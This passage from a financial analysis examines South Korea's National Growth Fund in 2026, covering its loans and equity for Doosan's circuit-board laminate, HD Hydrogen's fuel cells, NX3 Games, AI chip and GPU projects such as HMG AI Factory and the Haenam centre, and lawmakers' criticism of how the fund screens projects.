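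The insulation matters because it absorbs part of every signal. If we ignore other losses, the fraction of a signal's power that gets through is:

fraction = exp(−2π × *f* × *L* × √*ε* × tan *δ* / *c*)

Here *f* is the signal's frequency, *L* is the length of the track and *c* is the speed of light. *ε* measures how much the insulation slows the signal, and tan *δ*, the "loss tangent", measures how much of the signal's energy it absorbs. Ordinary board material has an *ε* of about 4.2 and a loss tangent of about 0.02. A very good grade typically has values of 3.2 and 0.002.

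A link that carries 112 gigabits per second uses frequencies up to about 28 gigahertz. At that frequency, only 0.25% of the signal's power would get through 25 centimetres of the ordinary material, compared with 59% for the better one. At 1 gigahertz, the ordinary material would let through 81%, so cheap laminate works well in a washing machine but badly in an AI server, where chips constantly exchange data. A weak signal causes errors or requires extra chips to boost it.

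AI servers also need more of the material. *두산, CCL에 역대 최대 9700억 투자...한·중 생산라인 확대* (전, 2026) reports that boards are getting larger as chips become more powerful. Sales at Doosan's electronics division rose 86% in 2025 to 1.9 trillion won, and some of its production lines are running above their rated capacity. A factory can usually sustain this for a while by adding shifts or delaying maintenance, but it has little room for new orders.

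Doosan announced its expansion on 17 September, ten weeks before the fund approved the loan. It planned to spend 420 billion won in South Korea and 550 billion won in China, according to *Doosan to invest record W970b for high-end CCLs on AI boom* (Ahn, 2026). The South Korean lines will make laminate for optical modules, which turn electrical signals into light for fibre-optic cables. The Chinese plant will make laminate for network switches and AI accelerators, the chips that run AI models. Doosan said it wanted to keep its core optical-module technology at home, while China was close to the big circuit-board makers.

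Most of the South Korean money will go to Gimje, in the same province as Saemangeum. On 27 October, Doosan signed an agreement to spend 399.2 billion won on a factory there and hire about 200 people (김, 2026, *(주)두산, 김제에 3,992억원 규모 증설 투자*). Production should start in the second half of 2028.

The 530 billion won of loans is more than the 420 billion won that Doosan planned to spend on South Korean production. The fund can provide at most 90% of a project's cost when it lends alone, so the project would have to cost at least 589 billion won. The research centre probably accounts for much of the difference, but the project may also include production lines that were not in the September plan.

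Doosan expects the project to raise its capacity by about 50%. Its plans in South Korea and China together would raise CCL capacity to 2.7 times its current level by 2029, according to *SK실트론 인수·CCL 증설에 3조원대 베팅···두산, 반도체 명가 재건 나선다* (이, 2026). If both figures start from the same base, this project would add 50 units for every 100 of current capacity, and the other plans would add 120. South Korea would then be financing the smaller part of the expansion, although it would keep some of the most sensitive work.

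The loan looks fairly safe, since a year's interest on 530 billion won at 3% would be about 16 billion won, and Doosan earned an operating profit of 1.29 trillion won in the first nine months of 2026. But Doosan is making several large investments at once. In July it agreed to pay 2.3 trillion won for 70.6% of SK Siltron, which makes the silicon wafers that chips are built on. It is also building a 180 billion won CCL plant in Thailand, which the state-owned Export-Import Bank of Korea is supporting with $110 million (문, 2026, *수은, 두산 'AI 반도체' 태국 생산거점에 1억1000만 달러 지원*).

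All three CCL expansions should begin production in the second half of 2028. *두산, 중국 CCL 증설에 5500억...2028년 하반기부터 가동* (전, 2026) gives the same date for the Chinese plant. Doosan is therefore counting on data-centre companies still wanting far more high-grade laminate in two years. If they cut their spending, Doosan could have too few orders for its three new plants.

### HD Hydrogen: shares with a way out

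HD Hydrogen, founded in 2024, develops solid oxide fuel cells. A fuel cell produces electricity from fuel through a chemical reaction, without burning it in an engine. In a solid oxide cell, a thin ceramic layer separates the fuel from the air, typically at 600 to 1,000 degrees Celsius:

1. On the air side, oxygen picks up electrons and becomes negatively charged particles called ions.
2. The ions pass through the hot ceramic, which blocks electrons.
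3. On the fuel side, the ions combine with hydrogen to make steam and release the electrons.
4. The electrons flow back to the air side through a wire, and this flow is the electric current.

One cell produces only about a volt, so manufacturers connect many cells in a "stack". *HD Hydrogen secures W400b in state-backed investment* (Lim, 2026) reports that the company also works on electrolysis, which reverses the reaction and uses electricity to make hydrogen from water.

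Solid oxide cells are efficient and can also run on natural gas, which their heat helps break down into hydrogen and carbon monoxide. This makes them easier to sell while clean hydrogen is scarce and expensive, but they still emit carbon dioxide when they run on natural gas. The high temperature is also the main engineering problem, because ceramics can crack as they heat up and cool down, and the cells slowly lose power over years of use.

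HD Hydrogen will use the 400 billion won to build factories for cells and their components, many of which South Korea now imports. The stated target is to make enough cells each year to produce 100 megawatts (MW), about as much power as the 50,000 GPUs planned for Saemangeum would need.

The cost of each cell will depend on how much of their capacity the factories use. If they ran at full capacity for ten years, they would make 1,000 MW of cells, and the 400 billion won would add 400,000 won to the cost of each kilowatt. At a quarter of capacity, it would add 1.6 million won. HD Hydrogen therefore needs large, steady orders as well as a working product.

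A loan would suit such a young company badly. At 4% interest it would owe 16 billion won a year from the start, before the factories had sold anything. It will issue redeemable convertible preferred shares instead, half to the Advanced Strategic Industry Fund and half to private investors. Each word in the name gives investors a right:

- **Preferred:** they collect before ordinary shareholders if the company closes, though after its lenders.
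- **Convertible:** they can exchange their shares for ordinary ones at an agreed rate.
- **Redeemable:** under certain conditions, they can ask the company to buy the shares back.

Press reports do not include the conversion rate or the buy-back price. To show how the rights work together, we assume that investors can either convert all the new shares into 25% of the company or return them after five years for what they paid plus 3% a year. Amounts are in billions of won.

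| After five years | Best choice | All investors receive | Public fund's half |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Company is worth 3,000 | Convert and own 25% | 750 | 375 |
| Company is worth 1,200 and has enough profits | Return the shares | 464 | 232 |
| Company closes with 250 left after paying lenders | Collect before ordinary shareholders | 250 | 125 |

Investors would convert if the company were worth more than about 1,855 billion won, because a quarter of the company would then be worth more than the buy-back price. Below that value, they would rather return the shares.

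The redeemable shares protect investors well if HD Hydrogen is a modest success, but much less if its technology fails. South Korean company law allows a company to buy back such shares only out of its profits, so if HD Hydrogen loses money for years, its investors may have a right to repayment that they cannot use.

The private partners' investment is a good sign, because they are putting in as much as the state and would lose as much if they have the same terms. Lee reported that this is the fund's first investment in hydrogen. Fuel cells could supply data centres that cannot get a large enough grid connection, and some American data centres already use them. But HD Hydrogen did not mention data centres or AI in its announcement, so they are only a possible market for now.

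### NX3 Games: one studio in one fund

NX3 Games developed *Lord Nine*, an online role-playing game that the South Korean company Smilegate published in 2024. The 95 billion won for NX3 Games is the smallest amount in the round, but a very large sum for a small studio.

The fund mostly supports chips, batteries and robots, but games qualify because the government also counts cultural exports, often called "K-content", among the industries it wants to develop. 김's report on the August round listed K-content alongside robots as a main focus. In the spring, officials planned to divide the fund's 35 trillion won of indirect investment into about 20 smaller funds, partly to reach industries short of private capital, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Establishing a Growth Company Discovery Council*.

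Game studios often have trouble raising money because they pay their staff for years before a game earns anything, and they own little that a bank could sell if the game fails. But a successful game can reach millions of players abroad at little extra cost. If paying players spend an average of 100,000 won each and the studio keeps 35,000 won of that after app stores and the publisher take their shares, NX3 would need about 2.7 million paying players to earn back 95 billion won. Continuing costs, such as servers and updates, would raise that number.

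Other funding for games targets earlier stages. *넥슨, 2500억원 규모 민관 합동 펀드 출범* (문, 2026) reports that in June the game company Nexon started a programme with the government to invest 250 billion won in young studios over five years. NX3 alone is getting the equivalent of 38% of that amount, which shows how much more money a studio may need once it has a product and wants to grow.

The money will reach NX3 through a project fund, so the committee knew which studio it was voting on. Most of the National Growth Fund's indirect investment instead goes through blind funds, which had raised 7.2 trillion won by early December. The committee does not approve each company that a blind fund backs, according to 이데일리's *국민성장펀드 정책성펀드, 7.2조 규모로 조기 결성* (2026).

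A blind fund that puts equal amounts into 20 companies loses 5% of its money if one of them fails, and a success elsewhere can make up for it. A project fund that backs a single game has no other investments to offset a loss, so its investors could lose everything if the game sells poorly. The committee also has to judge the studio's prospects itself or rely on a manager who does, and even experienced publishers often guess wrong about which games will sell.

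NX3 is the first case of a "relay" that the FSC and the ministry for small businesses launched on 23 June. The Korea Fund of Funds, a state fund, first invests in private venture funds, whose managers buy small stakes in young companies. When one of those companies needs much more money, the National Growth Fund can provide it (류, 2026, *모태펀드-국민성장펀드 '투자 이어달리기' 가동…K-빅테크에 대규모 자금 붓는다*). Investors call this follow-on investment.

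The relay helps the larger fund because applicants have usually spent several years working with a professional investor, who has seen their accounts and knows whether they meet their deadlines. The relay also gives promising companies a reason to stay in South Korea when they outgrow local venture funds.

But it could also make public investments look better than they are. If an early fund pays 2 billion won for 10% of a studio, it values the whole business at 20 billion. If the National Growth Fund later buys new shares at a price that values the existing business at 200 billion, the early stake is worth 20 billion on paper, ten times what it cost. The state would have helped finance both the original investment and the apparent gain, even if the studio had not sold any more games. A private investor with a lot of its own money in the second round would make that price more believable.

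Press reports on the approval do not mention NX3 using AI to write code or draw scenery, though it may well do so, as many studios now do.

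## How much the fund has put into AI so far

The FSC says the National Growth Fund provided more than 8 trillion won to AI-related companies through November 2026. That is a little over a quarter of everything the fund had approved by then. The FSC's figure probably includes the 2.2 trillion won Hyundai package, which is larger than any AI deal the fund approved in the spring.

### What the running totals count

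Approvals sped up in the autumn, after a slower summer.

| Date in 2026 | Total approved so far (trillion won) |
|---|---:|
| End of April | 8.4 |
| End of May | 12.5 |
| End of August | 17.9 |
| 26 November | 28.3 |
| 2 December | More than 32 |

The total rose by 10.4 trillion won between the end of August and 26 November, and the November round accounts for only 4.3 trillion of that. Most of the rest presumably came from projects approved in September and October. Some may have come from investment funds, because the 28.3 trillion won total includes state money placed in them.

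The total then passed 32 trillion won within a week, without another large round of projects. By the end of November, private managers had finished raising 17 blind funds worth 7.18 trillion won, 89% more than the 3.8 trillion planned for the year, according to *국민성장펀드에 7.2조원 뭉칫돈···첨단산업 모험자본 공급 본격화* (박, 2026). Investors have committed this money, but the managers are only starting to choose companies. The total therefore includes several trillion won not yet assigned to any company, some of which will later go to AI companies.

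Adding all 7.18 trillion won to the earlier total of 28.3 trillion would give about 35.5 trillion. If the new total was between 32 and 33 trillion, roughly 2.5 to 3.5 trillion won of the blind-fund money had already been counted in the earlier total. The overlap is most likely the state's own contribution to those funds.

The FSC put the May round at 4.14 trillion won for five projects, but the five amounts in Digital Today's report add up to 1.84 trillion. Press reports do not explain the difference. The larger figure may include private loans to the same projects, or investment funds that KDB was setting up at the time.

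A widely available English report by Digital Today put the total at the end of April at about 84 trillion won, ten times the correct figure of 8.4 trillion given in Asia Business Daily's *National Growth Fund Invests 560 Billion Won in 'Sovereign AI' Firm Upstage*. A total of 84 trillion would have been more than half of the original five-year programme and three times what the fund had approved by late November. This is probably a translation error, because Korean writes 8.4 trillion as "8 trillion, 4,000 hundred-millions". Digital Today's figure of 39 trillion won for the Advanced Strategic Industry Fund should presumably be 3.9 trillion, or 46% of the total.

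w.media's *South Korea pouring trillions into its AI infrastructure* (2026) had the right total but described all of it as money for AI and its infrastructure. It also included loans for battery materials and medicines. For AI alone, the FSC counted 2 trillion won from January to April, according to the Financial Services Commission's *FSC Chairman visits Furiosa AI headquarters* (2026). The two are easy to confuse now, because the 8.4 trillion won for all industries in April looks much like the "over 8 trillion" for AI in November.

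### The main AI deals

The table shows the best-known AI deals of the spring, with Hyundai's for comparison. Amounts are in billions of won. "Public money" combines the Advanced Strategic Industry Fund, KDB, the state budget and an infrastructure fund run by IBK, another state-owned bank.

| Recipient | Date in 2026 | Form of finance | Purpose | Amount | Public money | Whole project |
|---|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
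| Naver | April | Loan | Expand a data centre in Sejong and buy GPUs | 400 | 400 | 922.1 |
| National AI computing centre | 30 April | Shares | Build a shared data centre in Haenam | 400 | 116 | About 2,500 |
| Upstage | 30 April | Shares | Develop language models | 560 | 130 | Not stated |
| Rebellions | By early June | Investment | Develop AI chips | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| FuriosaAI | 28 May | Shares | Make AI chips and design the next one | 800 | 400 | Not stated |
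| Smilegate | 28 May | Shares and loans | Build two data centres in Goyang | 500 | Up to 500 | Not stated |
| HMG AI Factory | 26 November | Shares and loans | Buy about 20,000 GPUs | 2,204.1 | 1,216 | 2,204.1 |

Newspapers can use very different headline figures for the same project, because its full cost can be several times the public money in it. The Naver and Haenam projects together cost about 3.4 trillion won. The finance arranged for them in April came to 800 billion won, of which 516 billion was public and only 358 billion came from the Advanced Strategic Industry Fund.

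Naver, which runs South Korea's leading search engine, is borrowing 43% of the cost of its expansion and covering the other 522.1 billion won itself. It will use the GPUs to improve its language model, HyperCLOVA X, and add AI to its search service. The loan's interest rate is in the 3% range, according to Asia Business Daily's *National Growth Fund Provides 400 Billion Won Low-Interest Loan for Naver*, slightly above the 2 to 3% officials first planned for such loans. HMG AI Factory may well pay a similar rate, though market rates could have moved since April.

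Upstage develops language models for companies and government agencies. It was valued at about 1.3 trillion won before the deal and would be worth 1.86 trillion with the 560 billion of new money. The Advanced Strategic Industry Fund's 100 billion won would buy 5.4% of the company. Private investors, including Mirae Asset and SK Networks, are supplying 430 billion won, more than three quarters of the round. That is some reassurance about the price, because they would lose more than the state if it were too high.

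FuriosaAI is a riskier investment because it does not yet have large sales. It designs neural processing units (NPUs), chips made specifically for AI, and began mass production of its second one, Renegade, in January 2026. The new money will pay for more Renegade chips and for a successor made with a more advanced manufacturing process and faster memory. Private investors are matching the 400 billion won of public money, including Naver, which had borrowed from the fund six weeks earlier.

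*국민성장펀드가 찍은 AI 3총사···'서비스' 아닌 '인프라'에 베팅* (유, 2026) pointed out that Upstage, Rebellions and FuriosaAI all make models or chips, and none is mainly a chatbot or agent business. Part of the aim is to make South Korea less dependent on Nvidia. The Hyundai package increases that dependence, at least for now, because its 20,000 GPUs will probably come from Nvidia. The public fund and its bank are putting three times as much into that purchase as into FuriosaAI.

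The two policies conflict less than they appear to. FuriosaAI's chips are for inference, or running trained models, while Hyundai mainly needs chips for training, where Nvidia's hardware and software are much harder to replace. But every large purchase from Nvidia gives more engineers a reason to write software for its chips, which makes it harder for a Korean rival to win them over later.

The game publisher Smilegate plans two data centres of 50 MW each. It will use part of the space and lease the rest to smaller companies, such as game developers. Half of the fund's 500 billion won is in shares and half is in subordinated loans. At the usual $10 million or so per megawatt, the buildings alone would cost about 1.3 trillion won, so the project needs much more money from elsewhere. Because the fund's loans are repaid after those of other lenders, the project can borrow the rest more easily.

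Smaller deals also support the AI industry. In May the fund approved a 20 billion won loan to Keunwoo, which makes electrical switchboards for AI data centres. In August it agreed to put 150 billion won into Wonik Robotics for a robot-hand factory and a centre for introducing AI into manufacturing. Private investors are to contribute another 200 billion won.

### Does the 8 trillion won include Hyundai?

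The FSC announced the AI total on 1 December, five days after the committee approved the Hyundai package. The Korea Herald described the total as direct investment and financial support for AI-related firms through November, but did not list the firms.

We can test the figure by adding up the deals. If the 2 trillion won that the FSC counted through April included private money, Naver, Haenam and Upstage account for 1.36 trillion of it, leaving about 640 billion for Rebellions and any other early deals. FuriosaAI, Smilegate and Keunwoo add 1.32 trillion won, and Wonik Robotics adds 350 billion.

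| | Trillion won |
|---|---:|
| FSC's AI total, January to April | 2.00 |
| AI deals in May | 1.32 |
| Wonik Robotics in August | 0.35 |
| **Subtotal** | **3.67** |
| HMG AI Factory | 2.20 |
| **Total with Hyundai** | **5.87** |

Reaching 8 trillion won without Hyundai would take at least 4.3 trillion won of other AI deals, but including Hyundai reduces the gap to about 2.1 trillion, which loans for the Haenam centre or a few projects from September and October could fill. It would also be odd for the FSC to leave Hyundai out of a total that runs through November, since it is the most obvious AI project the fund has backed. If the FSC included the full package, Hyundai accounts for about a quarter of the AI money.

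The sum does not settle the question, because "AI-related" can be defined broadly. Doosan's circuit-board material, for instance, might count as AI under one definition and as electronics under another. According to 이데일리's *금융위, 피지컬 AI 등에 16조 지원…"국민성장펀드 마중물* (2026), the FSC said on 1 July that it would supply about 16 trillion won in 2026 to six fields connected with physical AI: AI, robots, future cars, defence, semiconductors and batteries. Even a definition half as broad could bring the total to 8 trillion won without Hyundai.

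The 8 trillion won "provided" to AI companies almost certainly refers to money approved rather than money already paid. The fund expects to pay out 13.5 trillion won across all industries in the whole of 2027, so it is very unlikely to have paid 8 trillion won to AI companies alone in its first year. If the figure did mean money paid, it would include little or nothing for Hyundai, whose package the committee had only just approved.

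### Hyundai's GPUs and the shared centre at Haenam

The national AI computing centre is the closest comparison to HMG AI Factory. Both are special-purpose companies that will own thousands of AI chips and plan to borrow most of the money they need. They differ mainly in who can use the chips.

| | HMG AI Factory | National AI computing centre |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | About 20,000 GPUs | 15,000 chips, including GPUs and NPUs |
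| Cost | 2.2 trillion won | About 2.5 trillion won |
| Data-centre building | Not included | Included |
| Shareholders | Hyundai affiliates 51%, public fund 49% | Private investors 71%, state and state-linked funds 29% |
| Intended users | Hyundai group companies | Industry and researchers |
| Expected opening | Early 2030 at Saemangeum, with other sites until then | Not stated in reports of the April approval |

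Haenam costs 167 million won per chip (2.5 trillion won in total), compared with about 110 million for Hyundai, partly because the Haenam figure includes a data centre on a site of about 50,000 square metres. A separate company will pay for Hyundai's building. A building for Hyundai's 20,000 GPUs would need about 40 MW and cost roughly 0.54 trillion won at $10 million per megawatt. Including it would raise Hyundai's cost to 137 million won per GPU and cut the difference from about 50% to about 20%.

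The remaining difference could come from more expensive chips, a building with room to expand, or an early estimate that allows for unexpected costs. It is weak evidence of which project is better run. Haenam may also install some NPUs, which can differ greatly from Nvidia's GPUs in price and ability, so even the number of chips is only a rough measure of computing power.

The public stake is larger in Hyundai's company, which will serve one business group, than in the company that will run the national centre in Haenam. The public fund holds 49% of Hyundai's company. The state and state-linked funds are investing up to 116 billion won in the Haenam company for 29% of its shares, and private investors are supplying the other 284 billion won. The Advanced Strategic Industry Fund is investing 216 billion won in Hyundai's company, 12 times the 18 billion won it is investing in Haenam's.

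Loans may narrow this gap. Haenam's company planned to borrow more than 2 trillion won after the April approval, and public lenders could supply much of it. If the Advanced Strategic Industry Fund provided 57% of the loans, as it does for Hyundai, it would lend about 1.2 trillion won, slightly more than the 1 trillion won it is lending to HMG AI Factory. The committee's early support for Haenam may therefore be a small part of what the state eventually provides.

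Haenam's shareholders are also putting in less of the total cost, 16% compared with 20% for Hyundai's, so its lenders have less protection if the chips lose value. But part of Haenam's money is going into a building, which should outlast the chips.

Shared access gives the Haenam centre a clearer public purpose than Hyundai's project. A university team or young company that cannot buy thousands of GPUs could rent some for a few weeks, and the centre could then rent them to someone else. The government also plans to help export AI services developed there. Hyundai's GPUs may also benefit the public through better cars, robots and exports, but other South Korean companies will have to wait for those benefits to reach them.

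Hyundai is probably the safer borrower, though. HMG AI Factory knows who will use its chips, and some of those users are large, profitable companies. The Haenam centre has to attract many customers who could rent from Naver, Smilegate or a foreign cloud company instead. It may also have to keep prices low to help researchers and start-ups, which would leave less money to repay its loans. This is a good reason for the state to take more of the risk at Haenam than at Saemangeum, but so far it has put more money into Hyundai's company.

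The Haenam centre could also help the fund's other AI investments. If it buys NPUs from FuriosaAI or Rebellions, those companies will gain a large customer and a place where others can try their chips. Reports of the approval do not give the mix of GPUs and NPUs. A centre filled almost entirely with Nvidia GPUs would still provide shared computing, but would do little for the stated goal of relying less on foreign chips.

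### The plan for 2027

The FSC expects the fund to invest more than 10 trillion won in AI-related sectors in 2027, The Korea Herald reported. The whole fund's yearly goal is also rising, from 30 trillion to 40 trillion won. AI would receive about 25% of the 2027 total, compared with 8 trillion, or 28%, of the 28.3 trillion approved by late November 2026. AI's share would not grow unless the final figure is well above 10 trillion.

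Another package the size of Hyundai's would use more than a fifth of the 10 trillion won, and loans for Haenam could use a similar amount if they are made in 2027. Hyundai may also seek more funding, since it still has to pay for the Saemangeum building and another 30,000 GPUs.

The state budget is a separate source of money for AI. The government's proposed 2027 budget included 21.3 trillion won for AI and three megaprojects, nearly twice the 2026 amount, according to Yi (2026), in *President highlights growth fund as he seeks parliamentary backing for record budget*. The "growth fund" in that headline is a proposed 162 trillion won fund separate from the National Growth Fund. The budget's 21.3 trillion won can't be added to the National Growth Fund's 10 trillion to get a total for AI, because the budget figure also covers the megaprojects.

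### The national GPU target

South Korea aims to obtain more than 260,000 Nvidia GPUs. The science ministry announced the target on 31 October 2025, the same day Hyundai announced its own plan for 50,000. About 50,000 of the total are for public purposes and more than 200,000 for companies, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government Teams Up with Nvidia to Bring in 260,000 GPUs*.

According to NVIDIA (2025), the government's share would go to the national AI computing centre and to the cloud companies NHN Cloud, Kakao and Naver Cloud, and Samsung Electronics and SK Group would each have more than 50,000 GPUs. With Hyundai's 50,000, that leaves roughly 60,000 for Naver and any other companies.

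Hyundai's 20,000 GPUs are 40% of its own target and, assuming they come from Nvidia, count towards the national target of 260,000, making up just under 8% of it. Haenam's 15,000 chips could supply up to 30% of the public share, but any NPUs among them would not count because the target covers only Nvidia's GPUs. Together, the two projects would provide at most 35,000 GPUs, or 13% of the national target.

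The fund could not pay for all 260,000 GPUs in the target without giving up most of its other work. At Hyundai's price of about 110 million won each, they would cost 28.6 trillion won, slightly more than the fund had approved for all industries combined by late November. Samsung and SK can pay for much of their share from their own profits, and the fund's loans matter more for buyers that would otherwise delay or reduce their orders. It is harder to judge whether Hyundai is one of those buyers, because it announced its plan for 50,000 GPUs six weeks before the fund opened.

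## Disputes over scrutiny, large companies and risk

The National Growth Fund faced its most pointed public criticism on 8 October 2026, seven weeks before the committee approved the Hyundai package. Lawmakers questioned the FSC and KDB that day as part of the National Assembly's annual audit of ministries and public bodies. They asked whether anyone was really checking the fund's projects, why so much money went to large companies and the Seoul area, and who would pay for losses.

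Criticism of the Hyundai approval itself has been scarce. 도's article on the November round contains no outside comment. 이데일리 published a warning the day after the FSC's announcement, but it is about the fund's growth in 2027. The October complaints came before the committee voted on Hyundai's project, but they are still relevant because the project went through the same bank and committee.

### A committee that had approved everything

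Park Jun-tae, a lawmaker from the opposition People Power Party, said the fund management committee had approved all 30 proposals put to it. He also said some members had direct ties to companies that received money, according to 박 (2026), in *국민성장펀드 투자심의 공정성 논란*. Critics argued the review did little more than ratify decisions already made, according to 김 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 200조로 덩치 키우는 국민성장펀드…심의·쏠림·손실보전 '논란'*.

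FSC chairman Lee Eog-weon answered that the fund had review procedures and safeguards against conflicts of interest, and that he would be more careful about how it used its money. His answer does not show that these measures worked in any particular case. To check that, the Assembly would need to know which member had a tie to the company, whether that person stayed out of the discussion and how the others voted. One member of a committee of about seven can rarely decide a vote alone, but a member who knows a company well can easily influence colleagues who don't.

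The hearing also covered allegations of favouritism in two of the spring's AI investments, in the model developer Upstage and the chip designer FuriosaAI. Private investors joined both deals, but they may have done so partly because the state was investing, so their participation is weaker evidence of a fair price than it seems. It also doesn't explain why the fund chose these companies over their rivals. Comparing their applications with those of similar companies that KDB turned away would be a better test for favouritism.

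The committee's 30 approvals in a row suggest that it rejects very few proposals. If it had a 10% chance of rejecting each one, it would approve 30 in a row only about 4% of the time. If the chance were 2%, it would do so about 55% of the time. But the approval rate alone is not enough to tell a careless committee from one that receives only good proposals.

### Screening before the committee

KDB rejects many projects before the committee sees them. *정무위, 정책자금 배분·부실 관리 도마* (이, 2026) reported figures on this from Kim Hyung-yeon, a lawmaker from the small Rebuilding Korea Party. KDB was handling 268 cases but had received only 45 formal applications. It had refused support in 122 cases, including 115 for which it never received an application. No project had failed after passing the preliminary screening.

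KDB's screening could explain the committee's 100% approval rate, since staff at many lenders drop weak requests before a credit committee meets. KDB refused about 46% of its cases. Adding those 122 refusals to the committee's 30 approvals gives 152 decided cases, of which about one in five received money. This comparison is rough because the two counts may cover different dates and kinds of project.

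The most important decision then happens at the stage with the fewest records. Kim pointed out that KDB had not published its criteria for preliminary screening. A company that KDB discourages before it applies has no formal refusal to challenge, and lawmakers cannot easily compare its case with one that succeeded. The committee's later review is useful only if it changes the deals, for example by cutting the amount or demanding more collateral. A record of such changes would be better evidence of scrutiny than a few rejections.

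Kim also complained that some companies had a faster route. The fund quickly approved those recommended by the growth company discovery council, which the FSC created in April to find promising firms that banks overlook, while 66 projects on the ordinary route had waited almost a year. The fund was only ten months old, so these applicants must have approached it around when it opened. Hyundai's computing company won approval a little over seven months after the FSC named Saemangeum a megaproject.

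The council was set up partly for speed, and a young company can run out of money while it waits. But a company with an equally good product could spend a year in the queue if none of the council's members knows it.

KDB accepted part of the criticism. On 22 October it promised a checklist for preliminary screening and said it would publish its procedures and main criteria, according to *산은, 국민성장펀드 예비심사 체크리스트 도입* (박, 2026). It also said it would correct differences between what it told the public and what it did. The checklist probably came too late to affect the Hyundai deal much, since the size of the shareholders' investment seems to have been settled by 30 October.

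Another lawmaker, Han Chang-min of the Social Democratic Party, questioned how KDB measures "productive finance", the government's term for lending that helps businesses grow. Han noted that the 277.6 trillion won KDB reported in this category was equal to its entire loan book, while IBK, the other state-owned bank, counted only about 11% of its lending. Because KDB's figure includes every loan, it cannot show whether the bank is moving money towards better uses.

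### Large companies and the regions

When the fund opened in December 2025, the government said it would support small and medium-sized companies as well as national champions, Korea JoongAng Daily reported. In the November round, however, companies in large business groups receive 97.8% of the money.

The loans are even more concentrated, with all 3,393.3 billion won of November's lending going to Korean Air, Doosan and Hyundai's computing company. In April the Financial Services Commission had presented low-interest lending mainly as support for small and medium-sized firms.

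The same plan described special-purpose companies as a way to get large businesses to invest jointly in their suppliers. HMG AI Factory is a special-purpose company, but its customers are Hyundai's own affiliates. Hyundai could move closer to the FSC's aim, and bring in extra rent, by letting parts makers rent idle GPUs for crash simulations or factory planning.

The round looks much better on regional balance. The Hyundai package makes up 51% of the total, and if Doosan's loan covers the full cost of its 399.2 billion won factory in Gimje, the two projects bring North Jeolla Province's share to about 60%. That is well above the fund's 40% target for areas outside the capital region, even without Korean Air's factory in Busan.

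However, a target based on a project's official location can overstate what the region gains. Many of Hyundai's GPUs may run elsewhere until 2030, and the companies that make them are abroad. The FSC also plans a regional fund of at least 200 billion won a year, of which at least 60%, or 120 billion won, must go to regional businesses. The Hyundai package is 18 times that yearly minimum. One project by a Seoul-based group can therefore add more to the regional target than many years of investment in local companies, although the local companies may do more for the region per won.

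Park Min-kyu, of the ruling Democratic Party, raised a different concern at the audit, that the National Growth Fund may be drawing money away from smaller companies. The Korea Fund of Funds, the state fund that backs venture capital, had chosen 60 managers. Forty-two of them missed their first deadline for raising money, and 23 still had not finished after an extension. Managers chosen by the National Growth Fund finished raising money in three days.

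Song (2026), in *We're Fed Up with the National Growth Fund*, reported in July that investors were turning to the new fund while venture managers waited for answers. Park blamed the authorities' preferential rules, which may include the FSC's lower risk weight. The lower weight lets a bank invest four times as much in a qualifying policy fund with the same capital.

These figures do not prove that one fund took the other's money. Investors may have agreed to the National Growth Fund's terms before the three days began, and some venture managers might have struggled in any year. But if Park is right, the National Growth Fund could eventually suffer too, because it is meant to invest in companies like NX3 after venture funds have supported their early growth, and fewer venture funds would mean fewer such companies.

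### Did Hyundai need the money?

There is a strong case that Hyundai could have managed without the public fund. The fund's 1.216 trillion won is about 1% of what the group plans to invest in South Korea from 2026 to 2030. Hyundai announced its goal of 50,000 GPUs before the fund existed, and private lenders were willing to provide 763.3 billion won of the current package.

The affiliates also committed before the vote. 송 reported on 30 October that Hyundai Motor, Kia and three others had made their final decision to take part. But Hyundai was negotiating with KDB by then, so the affiliates probably expected public money. The dates don't show what they would have done without it.

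A company that can borrow to invest may still choose to wait. Hyundai Motor's operating profit fell 21% in the second quarter of 2026 despite record sales, as US tariffs and higher costs squeezed the company, according to *Hyundai's AI ambitions face investor reality check* (Lee, 2026). Foreign ownership of its shares fell from more than 35% in January to about 24.4% by early September, amid doubts about its AI plans. Managers under such pressure might well delay a project that will take years to pay off, and a public partner makes it easier to continue.

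Those doubts are also a reason for the state to be careful. Foreign investors may have sold mainly because of tariffs, but if they think Hyundai's AI spending will earn too little, the public fund is investing in the part of the business that worries them.

Supporters of public money can point to speed, shared risk and regional development. Speed matters because GPUs age quickly and Hyundai's rivals are training their own driving models. The fund is taking 49% of the shares, so Hyundai's affiliates have about half as much equity at stake as they would with full ownership.

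The regional argument is harder to judge. The FSC said it chose its second group of megaprojects for their effect on industry and regional economies. But Hyundai had signed its agreement to invest at Saemangeum in February, almost seven weeks before the FSC added the area to its list. Building beside an existing data centre would be simpler, so public money may have helped keep the project at Saemangeum, but it was probably not the only reason Hyundai chose the area.

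The public support should be judged by how much computing power it adds. If, over five years, the low-interest loan saved Hyundai's company a total of 45 billion won and the fund accepted a return on its shares 15 billion won a year lower than a private investor would, the support would be worth 120 billion won. The table shows how much support that is for each extra GPU.

| GPUs Hyundai would have bought anyway | Extra GPUs | Support per extra GPU (million won) |
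|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 20,000 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 12 |
| 18,000 | 2,000 | 60 |
| 19,000 | 1,000 | 120 |
| 20,000 | 0 | No extra GPUs |

The package costs about 110 million won per GPU. The support is a cheap way to double the order if Hyundai would have bought 10,000 GPUs anyway, but if it would have bought 19,000, the state is paying more for each extra GPU than the GPU costs. This calculation leaves out the value of getting the GPUs sooner, which could justify some support even if Hyundai would eventually have bought the same number without it.

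Hyundai's investment plans from before its talks with KDB would be the best evidence, if they showed how many GPUs it meant to buy and when. Written offers from private lenders would also help. If banks had offered the full amount at a slightly higher rate, public money probably affected Hyundai's borrowing costs more than its decision to invest. If they had refused or demanded guarantees that Hyundai could not give, the case for the fund would be much stronger.

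Hyundai's October goal was more than 10,000 GPUs at Saemangeum, about half the 20,000 that the November package pays for. Public money may have doubled the plan, but the October goal covered only one site at one date, and some of the 20,000 GPUs may run elsewhere.

The loan contract could provide clearer evidence. If it requires Hyundai to install a set number of GPUs at Saemangeum by a set date or repay the loan early, the state is at least getting a commitment in return for its support. Reports of the approval do not mention such a condition.

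### Who covers the losses

The audit also covered the government's practice of absorbing losses before private investors. The FSC defends this practice by arguing that private investors avoid projects that are risky or take many years to pay off. In April it said the public share of such investments would be subordinated to encourage private investors to take part.

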